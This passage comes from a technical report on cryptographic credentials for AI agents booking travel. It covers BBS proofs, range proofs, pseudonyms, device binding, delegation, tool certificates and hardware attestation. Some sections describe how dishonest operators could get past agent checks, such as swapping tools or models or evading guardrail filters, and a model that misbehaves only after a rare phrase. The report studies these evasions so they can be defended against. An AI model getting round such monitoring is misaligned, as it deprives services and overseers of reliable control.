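Each attribute the agent hides adds 32 bytes to a BBS proof. Three SD-BLS proofs would take 966 bytes. A BBS proof also stops agents from pooling their attributes, because one signature covers all of an agent's attributes.

### A nonce and an audience inside the challenge

The presentation header can hold any text. The agent puts the hotel's nonce and address in it, and the text goes into the hash that produces the challenge.

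Suppose a dishonest hotel forwards the presentation to a second hotel. If it leaves the header unchanged, the second hotel sees the wrong audience. If it changes the audience, the second hotel's hash gives a different challenge and the proof fails. The dishonest hotel can't compute new responses, because it doesn't know the agent's masks or secrets. It could fetch a nonce from the second hotel and give it to the agent as its own, but the agent would still name the first hotel as the audience.

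The cryptography shows only that the header belongs to the proof. The hotel's software still has to check that:

- the audience is the hotel's own address
- the hotel issued this nonce recently and has not accepted it before
- the hotel trusts this issuer for these attributes
- the permitted actions include the one the agent is asking for.

Looker and colleagues recommend using a random nonce from the service in most cases. A service that wants to avoid the extra exchange must have another way to ensure that presentation headers never repeat.

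The agent can also put a hash of the booking in the header, and the proof then works as a signature on the order.

Looker and colleagues suggest using BBS for OAuth access tokens. The agent would keep the token and send each service a new proof made from it, so a dishonest service or an eavesdropper would never get the token. They argue that this solves the same problems as DPoP without the work of creating and registering a key. That is true for tokens stolen in transit, but not for tokens stolen from the agent's storage. Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *Blind BBS Signatures*, point out that a leaked BBS signature allows impersonation, since anyone with the signature and the attributes can make valid proofs. A BBS credential is therefore as exposed to theft from Tern's database as an SD-BLS claim, unless each proof also requires a secret key held elsewhere.

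### Proving that a hidden number is large enough

In the presentation above, the hotel cannot tell whether the credential has expired or whether the limit covers the €140 room. A plain BBS proof can only reveal an attribute or hide it. *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026) adds range proofs, which prove that a hidden number lies between two bounds.

The agent first makes a separate commitment to the limit, C = m·J + s·K, where J and K are public points, *m* is the limit and *s* is a new random number. Because *s* is random, C could contain any limit. The agent must then show that C contains the limit the issuer signed. In the method Kalos and Bernstein specify, it uses the same mask for the limit in the signature proof and in a proof about C, so it sends one response for both. That response satisfies the equations of both proofs only if the limit is the same in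 each.

The agent can now prove that the limit is at least €140 and below €65,676, a range of 2¹⁶ values:

1. It subtracts the lower bound: 600 − 140 = 460.
2. It writes 460 in binary with sixteen digits. The ones stand for 256, 128, 64, 8 and 4.
3. It makes a commitment to each digit, so that the hotel cannot see which are ones.
4. It proves that each digit equals its own square, which is true only of 0 and 1.
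5. The hotel multiplies each digit's commitment by its place value, adds the results and checks that the total matches C with 140·J taken away.

If the limit were €100, the agent would have to write −40 with sixteen binary digits, which is impossible.

The expiry date works the same way. The credential expires at second 1798761599, and at 9:00 on 5 December the hotel's clock shows 1796461200. The agent proves that the credential's hidden expiry time is at least the hotel's time and below 2⁶³, the upper bound in Bormann's example, without revealing that 2,300,399 seconds remain.

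This works only if the issuer signed the number itself, because hashing does not preserve numerical order. In Bormann's sample credential, the issuer hashes the birth date as text, so the holder could not use this method to prove her age. Instead, the issuer supplies separate attributes for over 18, over 21 and over 65.

The hotel has to check the bounds as well as the proof. A dishonest agent with an expired credential could give last month's date as the lower bound, and the proof would still be valid. An agent that chose an upper bound just above its own limit would reveal that limit, so all agents should use the same upper bound.

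A hotel can also find the limit by asking repeatedly. It might quote €300 and get a proof, quote €700 and get none, then try a price in between. Ten quotes are enough to find any limit below €1,024 to the euro. Tern's program should therefore make the proof only for a price it is about to accept.

A range proof also does not show how much of the limit is left. If the €600 is meant to cover the whole trip, the agent could prove at five hotels in turn that its limit covers €140, and spend €700. The card network can stop this with payment mandates because it can recognise a mandate it has seen before, but nobody can tell from BBS proofs that they came from the same credential.

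Bormann has not yet defined the format of a range proof, so its size is uncertain. If each binary digit needs one 48-byte point and three 32-byte responses, the sixteen digits for the limit would take about 2.3 kilobytes and the 63 digits for the expiry date about 9 kilobytes. Together they would be more than twenty times as large as the basic proof. A nearer upper bound on the expiry date would make its proof smaller, since 32 digits cover 136 years.

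### What can still make an agent recognisable

A BBS proof is unlinkable, but the agent sends other things with it.

**The issuer header** goes to every service. If the issuer writes something unique in it, such as an email address or an expiry time to the second, services can use it to track the agent from one service to another. Looker and colleagues require the issuer to give many holders the same header, such as a country or a version number.

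**The layout** can also differ between credentials. The hotel can work out the total number of attributes from the size of the proof, and it sees the position of each attribute disclosed. If Inês's credential had eleven attributes and everyone else's had ten, she would be easy to track. Bormann gives every credential of one type the same layout and fills empty positions with a fixed decoy value.

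**The issuer's public key** identifies the agent if the issuer secretly uses a different key for each customer. Agents can detect this only by comparing the keys they have received or by checking them against a public record.

Revealing **rare values** defeats the purpose of hiding the other attributes. If Inês's agent reveals only "operator = Tern", she could be any of Tern's customers, but also revealing the list of permitted actions narrows the group. If she is the only customer who lets her agent search and reserve but not pay, the two attributes together identify her as well as a serial number would.

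The agent also needs good random numbers. Suppose its program uses the mask 11 for the spending limit twice. The first challenge is 4 and the response is 35, and the second challenge is 9 and the response is 65. The hotel can then calculate (65 − 35) / (9 − 4) = 6, which reveals the €600 limit. Reusing a mask can also expose the signature. Masks could repeat if Tern starts many processes from one saved copy of a running machine, because each process might then produce the same "random" numbers.

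Looker and colleagues also describe a risk for companies that filter outgoing traffic to prevent leaks. An attacker who controls the random number generator can hide stolen data in a proof, where it looks like any other random value. They recommend generating all the random numbers in a proof from a single seed, which leaves less room for hidden data.

### Revoking a credential that nobody can recognise

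The usual way to revoke a credential is to publish its serial number on a list. The hotel would look up the credential's number, 58203117, and refuse the agent if the number was listed. But the agent hides its serial number to avoid being recognised, so the hotel can't look it up.

Looker and colleagues suggest that the agent prove its hidden number is not on the list, but they do not specify how. The issuer could, for example, sort the revoked numbers and sign each gap between neighbours. An agent whose number fell between the neighbours 58203100 and 58203190 could then prove that its number lies in a signed gap, without showing which gap. The agent would need new signed gaps whenever the list changed, and the hotel would have to decide how old a list to accept. Bormann's draft defines additional proofs for ranges, for equality and for a device's key, but none for revocation.

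Short-lived credentials are simpler. If Tern's agent collects a new credential every week, a thief can use a stolen one for a week at most. Unlike a single-use SD-JWT, each credential works for any number of presentations, so the agent needs only 52 a year. The issuer could also put the expiry date in the issuer header. Everyone's credential would expire at the end of the same week, so the date would identify nobody, and the hotel could read it without a range proof. Bormann forbids this and requires expiry dates to be attributes. That protects holders from an issuer that writes dates precise enough to identify them, but it makes presentations larger.

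Neither method helps the hotel report a bad customer. If an agent makes fifty bookings and cancels them all, the hotel has fifty proofs that neither it nor the issuer can connect to one another or to a credential. The issuer can revoke the credential only if it learns of the problem another way, for example because the agent also gave the hotel a name or Tern reported a theft.

### Quantum computers and forgery

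The security of BBS depends on *x* being hard to work out from W. A large enough quantum computer could work it out, and its owner could then issue credentials in the issuer's name with any attributes. Services would have to stop accepting BBS credentials before that became possible.

The hidden attributes in old proofs would stay hidden, even from someone with unlimited computing power and the issuer's secret key, as Looker and colleagues note. In the small example, the same proof fits both a €600 limit and a €100 limit, so no amount of computation can reveal which one produced it. Likewise, a hotel that keeps Inês's proof from 2026 will not be able to extract her name from it decades later. The signature itself lacks this protection, but the agent has to keep it secret anyway.

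On 16 June 2026, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a first draft of quantum-resistant methods for signing credentials, according to CADE Project's *W3C publishes first draft of quantum-resistant cryptosuites for verifiable credentials*.

### Specifications that are still drafts

As of December 2026, no part of BBS appears to have become a finished standard. The cryptography is spread over four drafts. One of them, *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026), uses pseudonyms for services that need to recognise a returning holder.

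| What the draft covers | Latest known version | Stated expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and proofs | 8 January 2026 | 12 July 2026 |
| Blind signatures and commitments | 26 June 2026 | 28 December 2026 |
| Pseudonyms | 29 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Credential format and range proofs | 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The main draft, *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2026), is in its tenth revision. It expired in July, and no newer revision seems to have replaced it. The IETF's status record lists it as informational, so even the finished document will describe the method without being an internet standard.

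The basic proofs are the most mature part. Looker and colleagues supply sample keys, signatures and proofs for testing software. Kalos and Bernstein are still revising the samples for commitments. Bormann's draft is a first version by one person, with notes marking what is missing, including the format of range proofs and an analysis of whether signing numbers without hashing them allows any attacks. If two companies wrote range-proof software from it today, their programs probably could not read each other's proofs.

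W3C is working on a format for BBS credentials on the web. W3C (2024) made the specification a Candidate Recommendation in April 2024, which means it was ready for developers to try. It can't leave that stage until every feature has at least two independent implementations. W3C (2026) published a new draft on 7 April, but W3C's *vc-di-bbs cover page* still listed the specification at the same stage at the end of August. A lack of dedicated editors may be part of the reason. In January 2026, the group working on such formats called this lack "a major impediment" and was still deciding what it had to do to finish the BBS specification, according to the minutes in W3C CCG's *CCG Data Integrity 2026-01-16* (2026).

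## Binding a BBS credential to one agent

Anyone who copies a BBS credential from Tern's database can make valid proofs from it. The thief's proofs are as unlinkable as the agent's, so no service would notice that two parties were using one credential.

To prevent this, each proof can require a separate secret, either a number that the issuer signs without seeing or a private key inside a secure chip.

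### Blind issuance

*Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein) lets the agent add its own secret to the credential. The example from the previous section had two attributes, Tern and the €600 limit, which gave B = 30. Suppose there are two more public points, J = 4 and K = 6.

1. Tern's program picks a secret, 7, and a random blinding factor, 2. It computes the commitment C = 7×4 + 2×6 = 40 and sends it to the issuer.
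2. It also sends a proof, of the same kind as Schnorr's, that it knows the two numbers behind C.
3. The issuer checks the proof, adds C to B and signs the total: A = (30 + 40) / (8 + 2) = 7.
4. The agent receives a signature of the usual 80 bytes.

The issuer can't work out the secret from C, because a secret of 1 with a blinding factor of 6 would also give 40. The proof in step 2 stops the agent from changing its attributes. Without it, a dishonest agent could add 94 times the spending limit's point to C. The issuer would think it was signing a limit of 6 (€600), but the agent would have a signature on a limit of 100 (€10,000).

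In each presentation, the agent treats the secret and the blinding factor as two more hidden attributes, which adds two responses (64 bytes in total) to the proof. A thief who has the signature and all ten attributes can't compute those responses.

This protects the agent if the credential leaks from the issuer's database, since the issuer never had the secret. It doesn't help if Tern stores the secret beside the credential and a thief copies both. Secure hardware could keep the secret from being copied, but the chips in phones can't do BBS calculations.

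### A device key that stays hidden

Phone chips can generally produce only ECDSA signatures on the P-256 curve. Bormann's credential format works with these chips by putting the chip's public key inside the BBS credential.

1. The issuer splits each of the key's two coordinates in half and signs the four resulting numbers as attributes that the agent must always hide.
2. The hotel sends a nonce, which the agent puts in the presentation header with the hotel's address.
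3. The chip signs the header.
4. The agent proves that it has a valid signature on this header from the key hidden in its credential.

The agent can't simply send the chip's signature, because anyone can calculate the public key from a complete ECDSA signature and its message, and the key would make the agent recognisable. Bormann left the method for step 4 open. Celi, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding*, supply one. They rewrite the check of an ECDSA signature as:

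```
z·K = M + Q
4×3 = 7 + 5
```

The agent hides Q, the chip's public key, and z, a number derived from the signature. It can reveal K because K is a random point that the chip creates for this signature alone. The hotel calculates M from K and the header.

The agent first copies its commitment to Q onto another curve, where calculations with P-256 coordinates are easier to prove. It then commits to the total, 12, and proves that this is M + Q. Finally, it has to prove that it knows how many times K goes into 12, without revealing the 4:

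- It picks a random number, say 9, and commits to 9×3 = 27 and (9 − 4)×3 = 15.
- It proves that 12 + 15 = 27, with the 12, the 15 and the 27 all hidden.
- A hash of the messages so far gives a 0 or a 1, which decides whether the agent reveals the 9 or the 5. The hotel checks the number against the matching commitment.

Either number alone is random, but together they would give 9 − 5 = 4. Someone who doesn't know z can prepare an answer to only one of the two challenges and so passes half the time. The agent therefore repeats this 128 times, which makes the proof large.

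There are smaller proofs, which write the whole calculation as a circuit, a long list of simple equations that a general-purpose proof system checks together. In July 2026, Celi and colleagues presented these figures for phones:

| Method | Proof size | New phone | Old phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rounds, as above | 122 KB | 0.29 s | 0.72 s |
| Circuit, with the Bulletproofs system | 1.5 KB | 0.21 s | about 1.2 s |
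| Circuit, with the PLONK system | 4.3 KB | 0.70 s | about 3.6 s |

Celi and colleagues chose the largest proof for their draft standard because it relies only on simple, long-studied techniques. One such proof would add little data to a hotel booking, but if the search API required one with each of its 10 million daily searches, it would receive 1.2 terabytes of proofs a day. *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026), an earlier version of the research, reports that checking took 680 milliseconds for a proof made of repeated rounds and 54 milliseconds for the Bulletproofs version. An API would do better to check the device key once and then issue a short-lived token.

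Celi and colleagues say the lack of such a method was a key reason the EU's identity wallet started with batches of single-use credentials instead of anonymous ones. Their draft doesn't yet specify exactly what goes into each hash, so it can't ensure that products from different companies will work together.

### What counts as a device in a data centre

Tern's agent runs on rented servers, so its key would probably be in a hardware security module, a locked-down machine that signs for programs elsewhere in the data centre. The EU's wallet rules allow a similar arrangement for people whose phones lack a good enough chip. Friedrichs, Harding and colleagues (2025) warn in *Device-Bound Anonymous Credentials With(out) Trusted Hardware* that this arrangement can destroy the privacy of anonymous credentials. If the module signs headers that contain each service's address, such as the hotel's,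 its operator learns every service the agent visits.

Blind BLS signatures solve this. Suppose the header hashes to 5, the fixed point is 2, and the module's secret key is 3, so its public key is 3×2 = 6. The agent picks a random number, 4, adds 4×2 to the 5, and sends the module 13. The module returns 3×13 = 39. The agent subtracts 4×6 and gets 15, which is 3×5, the module's signature on 5. The module never sees the 5 itself. The agent then adds a random key of its own to the signature and the public key, much as SD-BLS does with its session key, and proves that the resulting public key is a disguised form of the key in its credential.

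The disadvantage is that the module can only count presentations. It can't refuse to make one to an unapproved service or record where it went. Friedrichs and colleagues prove that an attacker who gets ten signatures from the module can make at most ten presentations.

A hardware module stops anyone from copying the key, but not from copying the agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent, unlike a person, has no single body that persists and resists cloning. If Tern allows it, a second copy of the agent can use the module too, so the credential is bound to whatever programs can use the module rather than to one agent.

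Tern can limit which programs can get signatures from the module. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIRE, software that checks a program before giving it an identity, for example by comparing a hash of its code with a registered value. If the module required a similar check, a thief who copied the agent to his own server couldn't get a signature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks cloud platforms to provide trusted environments so that stolen credentials are useless outside them. It also calls for new checks when an agent's model changes.

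A subagent inside Tern's approved program can use the same key, and the hotel won't know that the subagent exists. Gull's booking agent runs elsewhere, so it would need either access to Tern's module or its own credential.

### A pseudonym at each service

With either kind of binding alone, the hotel can't tell whether it has dealt with an agent before. In *BBS per Verifier Linkability*, Kalos and Bernstein add a pseudonym that lets a service recognize a returning agent. The agent computes the pseudonym from a secret and a context, which is text that the service specifies, usually its own address.

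The agent and the issuer create the secret together. Suppose the agent picks 5 and sends the issuer a commitment to it. The issuer picks 2, adds it to the commitment before signing, and sends the 2 to the agent. The secret is now 7. The issuer doesn't know the secret because it never saw the 5, but it ensures that no two agents have the same secret by choosing a different number for each agent.

To compute a pseudonym, the agent hashes the context to a point and multiplies the point by the secret:

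```
hotel API:   context hashes to 3    pseudonym = 7×3 = 21
search API:  context hashes to 5    pseudonym = 7×5 = 35
```

On a real curve, the two services can't feasibly work out the 7 or tell whether the two pseudonyms come from the same secret. The agent also proves that it computed its pseudonym from the secret in its signed credential, so it can't make up a pseudonym or use someone else's.

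After two bookings and a search, the services' records might look like this:

```
hotel API,   1 December:  pseudonym = 8f2c...  over 18 = yes       proof = 51d0...
hotel API,   5 December:  pseudonym = 8f2c...  over 18 = yes       proof = e7a3...
search API,  5 December:  pseudonym = d071...  country = Portugal  proof = 09bb...
```

The hotel can see that the customer from 1 December has returned. It can offer a discount, or refuse the next booking if the agent has cancelled fifty. It doesn't learn Inês's name unless the agent discloses it, and it can't find her searches in the search API's records.

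The search API could use its address and the date as the context. It could then limit each agent to 1,000 searches a day without being able to link an agent's searches from different days. But services can also abuse the choice of context. If the hotel and the search API both asked for the context "travel", they would receive the same pseudonym. Tern's program should therefore refuse any context that doesn't contain the address of the service asking for it.

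Sometimes an authority needs to link a user's activity across services. Kalos and Bernstein give the invented example of a buyer of hazardous chemicals, who uses a different pseudonym with each vendor so that vendors can't compare orders. The vendors report every purchase to a monitor, and the buyer gives the monitor the secret behind the pseudonyms. The monitor multiplies each vendor's context point by this secret to get the buyer's pseudonym with that vendor, then uses it to find the buyer's purchases. The monitor can't buy chemicals in the buyer's name, because it has neither the signature nor the separate secret that binds the credential. But it can recognise the buyer's later purchases for as long as the buyer keeps the same pseudonym secret.

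### Stolen secrets, extra identities and quantum computers

Kalos and Bernstein warn that a thief could impersonate the agent if the issuer reuses its part of the secret. Suppose a thief steals the agent's 5 and requests his own credential. If the issuer adds 2 again, the thief also gets 7, and the hotel recognizes him as the returning customer.

The issuer may reuse its own number when it renews a credential for the same agent. If it doesn't, an agent with weekly credentials would get a new pseudonym every week, and the customer with fifty cancellations could return as a new customer. The agent could still change its pseudonym by changing its own number, because the commitment hides that number from the issuer. To prevent this, the issuer would have to require a proof that the agent's number is the same as before.

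A pseudonym also belongs to a credential rather than a person. If Inês gets five credentials, the search API treats her as five customers and allows her 5,000 searches a day. Tern can either have copies of its agent share a secret, which gives them one shared quota and reputation, or get each copy its own credential, which multiplies the quota. Only the issuer can limit how many credentials each principal gets.

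A powerful enough quantum computer could calculate the secret 7 from the hotel's pseudonym and again from the search API's, and so match visits from 2026 even many years later. Hidden attributes in BBS proofs don't have this weakness.

As a partial remedy, Kalos and Bernstein propose giving each agent several secrets. Two secrets define a straight line. Each context determines a position along it, and the agent multiplies the context's point by the line's height at that position. A quantum computer could find the heights, but some line passes through any two of them, so two pseudonyms could just as easily belong to different agents. Two secrets therefore protect two pseudonyms but not three, because a third height on the same line would show that all three belong to one agent. The draft is inconsistent about this limit, requiring fewer pseudonyms than secrets in one sentence and allowing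 equal numbers in the next. Kalos and Bernstein have not yet supplied the proof.

Each secret adds 32 bytes to every presentation, so protecting a year of daily pseudonyms at the search API would add about 12 kilobytes. The issuer also signs the number of secrets, because otherwise a dishonest agent could leave out a secret on some visits and get a second pseudonym at the same hotel.

### Lending a credential on purpose

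Device binding comes from research that treats lending a credential as fraud. Friedrichs and colleagues want to prevent a malicious Alice from letting her friend Bob copy and use her credentials. Inês, however, wants to lend her authority to an agent, within limits.

She could give the agent **her own credential and secret**. The agent could then prove anything about her at any service, with no €600 limit. The hotel couldn't tell the agent from her, so if it blocked the agent's pseudonym, it would also block her.

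If her key is in her phone, she can't hand it over, but the agent can forward each header to the phone for a signature. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for hardware-held agent keys, includes human approval of single actions across devices. Inês would have to be available for every booking. (Alice could help Bob in the same way, by signing the headers he forwards. Device binding prevents copying, but it can't stop a willing holder from lending.)

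The issuer could instead give the agent **a narrower credential of its own**, like this report's ten-attribute example. The agent has its own secret and pseudonyms, and the issuer can revoke its credential without affecting Inês's. Presentations require no more resources than before. But the issuer learns that she uses Tern and how much she lets it spend, and if Tern wants Gull to make the booking, Gull's agent also needs a credential from the issuer.

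With **delegatable anonymous credentials**, Inês can create the narrower credential herself. The issuer signs her key, she signs the agent's key with its permissions, and the agent can sign Gull's. Gull's agent then proves that a valid chain of signatures leads back to the issuer, without showing the links. In a payment mandate, the hotel would see every link. *Practical UC-Secure Delegatable Credentials with Attributes and Their Application to Blockchain* notes that a visible chain can reveal how an organisation is structured.

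Belenkiy, Camenisch and colleagues (2008), in *Delegatable Anonymous Credentials*, built an early version of delegatable credentials from proofs. The next holder can re-randomise a proof so that it looks new, then extend it, so the proof grows with every delegation. Mir, Slamanig and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Delegatable Anonymous Credentials From Equivalence Class Signatures*, used one signature over a list of commitments, one for each level. Each new holder re-randomises the list and moves the signature to its own key. The signature stays the same size, but the agent has to show the whole list.

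In *PCC*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) object that the holder still learns something about the chain in all these schemes. In the *Practical UC-Secure* scheme, Gull would receive the keys and attributes of everyone above it, including Inês. Even in the scheme by Mir and colleagues, Gull could still count the levels.

Their own credential contains a proof about the chain instead of the chain itself. When Tern delegates to Gull, Tern's program replaces the old proof with a new one, which shows that the old proof was valid and that Gull's permissions are a subset of Tern's. Tern could pass on "search" and "reserve" without passing on "pay". Lowering the spending limit from €600 to €200 would need an additional rule, because €200 isn't a subset of €600.

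| | What Gull learns about the chain | Size of a presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Belenkiy and colleagues | its length | grows with each link |
| *Practical UC-Secure* scheme | every key and attribute | grows with each link |
| Mir and colleagues | its length | about 512 bytes for three levels, plus 48 for each further level |
| Wang and colleagues | nothing beyond what the system permits | 7.3 KB at any length |
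| Wang and colleagues, quantum-resistant | nothing beyond what the system permits | 158 KB at any length |

The sizes for Mir and colleagues' scheme come from applying Wang and colleagues' formula to the curve that BBS uses. By that formula, a chain needs about 145 levels for the constant-size proof to be the smaller one, and the chain from Inês to Gull has three. Better reasons than proof size to use the newer scheme are that it hides the chain from Gull and has a quantum-resistant version. Services can check the smaller proof in about 36 milliseconds and the larger in about 4, and each quantum-resistant delegation takes about a second.

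Hiding the delegation chain makes disputes harder to resolve. If Gull's agent books the wrong room, the hotel can't tell whether Gull exceeded its permissions or Tern passed on the wrong ones, and under Wang and colleagues' scheme Gull may not know who delegated to Tern. The drafts for BBS credentials don't define this kind of delegation, so for now an agent with a BBS credential has to get it from the issuer.

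## Certificates for an agent's tools and permissions

The issuer's credential for Inês's agent describes the software as well as Inês. It names model version 4.1 and permits the agent to search, reserve and pay, but does not list the agent's tools, which determine what the agent can do. Suppose the issuer approves an agent that can only read web pages and fill in booking forms, and a month later Tern adds a tool that runs any code. The credential remains valid. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this silent capability escalation.

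Services have reasons to check such details. A hotel might refuse bookings from a model version with a known fault, and a company that gives an agent access to its files needs to know whether the agent can also send them elsewhere. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a regulator that allows only one approved model version on a trading platform.

Operators have reasons to hide the same details. Competitors can learn from a full list which tools and model the operator uses, and attackers can learn which weaknesses to try. An unusual combination of tools can also make an agent recognisable. Ramil and colleagues point out that the model's hash alone does not, because all agents of one release share it.

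### Agent cards with hidden fields

Agents that call one another using the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) find each other through agent cards. Each card is a file, stored at a fixed web address, that lists the agent's name, skills and login methods. The operator writes the card, and Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for the model or its behaviour. Anyone who fetches the card can read all of it.

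Nandakumar and Jennings (2026), in *SD Agent*, propose that a registry sign the card as an SD-JWT, so that the agent can withhold some fields. What it reveals depends on who is asking:

| Context | What the card reveals |
|---|---|
| Public | name, description and names of skills |
| Internal, for colleagues in the same organisation | also the agent's addresses, technical capabilities and operator |
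| Diagnostic, for troubleshooting | also the login methods and version details |

The hotel could learn that Tern's agent books rooms, while Tern's engineers could see everything. But the draft does not fully support its own table, because every card, including public ones, shows the software version and the agent's main address. The sample card also puts the whole list of skills behind one hash, so the agent can't reveal the skills' names without also revealing their descriptions and examples.

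A more dangerous mistake in the worked examples is that they use the same salt for every field. If a programmer copied this, anyone who received one field would have the salt for all the others and could guess a hidden field with few likely values, such as the file formats the agent accepts.

An agent's card can hide what the agent does, but it always shows an identifier that must stay the same in all of that agent's cards. Two services can therefore compare identifiers to tell that they are dealing with the same agent. Nandakumar and Jennings write that services cannot match an agent's presentations, because the salts differ and the registry can issue cards in batches, but neither measure changes the identifier.

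The draft relies on SD-JWT's key-binding token for replay protection. Services must reject any token more than five minutes old, but the nonce is optional, so a service that doesn't request one could accept a copied token until it is five minutes old. The draft has expired, and Nandakumar and Jennings have replaced it with a new one.

### Proving something about a hidden list of tools

Zhou's certificate is meant to become invalid when the agent's tools change. A language model processes both its tool descriptions and the user's messages as text, but the program around the model can distinguish them. The certificate covers the tools but not the conversation, so Inês can give new instructions without a new certificate.

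1. For each tool, the issuer records the name, version, permissions and a hash of the source code.
2. It hashes the whole list and signs the result with the model's name and version, the agent's trust level and the expiry date.
3. Before each action, a checker hashes the agent's current list of tools and refuses the action if the result differs from the signed hash.

Hashing a tool's code detects changes made under the same name and version number. For a closed-source tool, however, the issuer can hash only the public description, so the supplier could change the code without changing the hash. Operators also need a new certificate after each update. Zhou suggests approving a range of versions to reduce this work, but a harmful update within that range would also pass.

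In the basic design, the service must see the whole list to compute the hash. A second design uses BBS+, which lets the agent reveal the names of its tools and hide its model version and rate limit. The agent can also prove statements about hidden values, such as that its model is one of two approved ones or that its trust level is high enough. A higher trust level lets an agent use more sensitive accounts and data, and an agent can't give a subagent a higher level than its own.

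Zhou measured the cost on a computer with an Apple M2 chip, using a certificate with sixteen attributes:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Check a chain of ordinary certificates, about three signatures | 0.097 ms |
| Check a BBS+ certificate with every attribute visible | 12.27 ms |
| Make a proof that reveals six of the sixteen attributes | 14.66 ms |
| Check that proof | 13.80 ms |

Checking the proof takes 142 times as long as checking the ordinary chain. Most of the extra time comes from using BBS+ at all, since hiding ten attributes adds only about 1.5 milliseconds. The hotel would not notice the difference, but the search API, at 10 million searches a day, would need about 38 hours of processor time daily, or two cores. These figures cover only revealing and hiding attributes. Zhou did not time proofs about hidden values, such as a minimum trust level, which would take additional time.

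The agent is also supposed to prove that its current tools match the signed hash, but its own program supplies the list of tools. A dishonest operator could submit the approved list and use other tools. A gateway between the agent and its tools can catch this because the agent's tool calls pass through it. Zhou built one, and it detected all five attacks in a demonstration, including an added tool and a forged certificate. The gateway would not detect calls to a tool that the operator connected by another route.

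### Proving that one request is allowed

A certificate describes what an agent may do in general, but the hotel has to decide about one booking. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, want the agent to prove that a particular request satisfies the service's policy. The hotel would see the agent's identifier, a hash of the request, a hash of the circumstances, the policy's identifier, a nonce and the time. The proof would show four things:

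- The agent knows the secret behind the identifier.
- The request matches its hash.
- The circumstances, such as the risk level of the session, match their hash.
- The agent's private attributes, the request and the circumstances together satisfy the policy.

Suppose the policy requires the agent's limit to cover the price. For an order of one room at €140, the agent proves that its limit is high enough without revealing that it is €600. As in a payment mandate, the hash ties the proof to that one order.

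None of the four conditions requires an issuer's signature on the private attributes, so a dishonest agent could invent a limit of €10,000 and prove that it satisfies the policy. A practical version would need a fifth condition requiring a trusted issuer's signature on these attributes, which a BBS+ certificate provides. The agent's identifier is also public, so services could link its visits if it used the same one everywhere.

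The prototype uses Groth16, a system that produces very small proofs but needs a one-time setup for each policy. Anyone who kept the secret numbers from the setup could forge proofs. In twenty runs on a desktop processor, the prototype took an average of 352 milliseconds to make a proof and 309 to check it, and each proof was 805 bytes. Both times include starting the software from the command line, which probably accounts for most of the checking time, since Zhou checked Groth16 proofs of a different statement in 1.3 milliseconds.

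The prototype omits the circumstances and the policy identifier. It also probably computes the request's SHA-256 hash outside the proof, because the whole calculation consists of 531 simple equations and a SHA-256 hash normally takes tens of thousands. If so, the proof doesn't show that the agent tested the policy against the request behind the hash.

A copied proof still passes verification, so the service's gateway must check for replay separately. It keeps a list of used nonces and rejects any proof with a nonce on that list or an old timestamp. The proof covers both the nonce and the timestamp, so a thief can't replace them. An attacker who controlled the gateway could accept replays but still couldn't transfer the proof to another agent or request.

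Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that an authorised request may differ from the one a system carries out. This matters little if the hotel checks the proof and processes the same order itself. But if a gateway at Tern checks the proof and returns control to the agent's program, the program could send a different order. Circumstances can also change after the check, such as when Inês cancels the trip.

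### Which software is running

Tern could obtain a certificate for version 4.1 and then run a cheaper model. The certificate would still be genuine, because it shows only what the issuer signed. Hardware attestation provides evidence about the software that is running:

1. The processor loads a program into a protected area, which the machine's owner can't read or alter, and records a hash of it, called a measurement.
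2. The program handles a request. The hardware then signs the measurement together with a hash of the input and the output.
3. The service checks the signature with a key from the chip maker or cloud company, compares the measurement with that of the approved program, and recomputes the hash of the input and output.

The service has to know which program a measurement stands for. Tern could publish its code, but then its competitors would have it too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes an alternative in which an auditor inspects the code privately and ties its findings to the measurement. A service can then rely on the audit without seeing the code. But if only Tern runs that program, the measurement identifies Tern even when the credential hides the operator. The IETF's attestation architecture, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) summarises, separates the verifier of the evidence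 from the party that relies on the result. A verifier could therefore tell the hotel only that the program is approved.

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) keep the agent private by measuring only the software around it. They put a public safety filter, the guardrail, in the protected area, then load the operator's agent without measuring it. On Amazon's cloud, the hardware took 98 milliseconds to produce each signed document, and users could check it in 5 milliseconds. Responses took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. The protected machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run the agent.

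A valid document shows that the filter ran, but not that it worked. One filter in the test caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a dishonest operator can study the public code to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. Their agent also used GPT-5.1 through an outside company's API, and in such cases the measured program can show which API it called, but not which model the company ran.

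Zhou notes that most companies selling access to models don't offer hardware attestation, and suggests that an auditor rerun recorded requests and compare the answers. This works much better for some models than for others. With randomness set as low as possible, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed at 98.7% of character positions on average. The figure for Kimi K2.5 was 16.9%, not far above the 11.4% average between different models. Even if 50 randomly chosen requests pass, the auditor can be 99% confident only that the model would fail on no more than about 9% of requests, so the test could miss a model that misbehaves only after one rare phrase.

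Attestation can also miss a new tool, because an agent may find tools while it runs without changing its program's measurement. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) therefore compares the model, the tools and a hash of the agent's standing instructions with approved values just before the model runs. So far this is a simulation that makes the comparisons in one process, without signed hardware reports. It doesn't show that the checks would work against a dishonest operator.

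### Valid proofs from a misled agent

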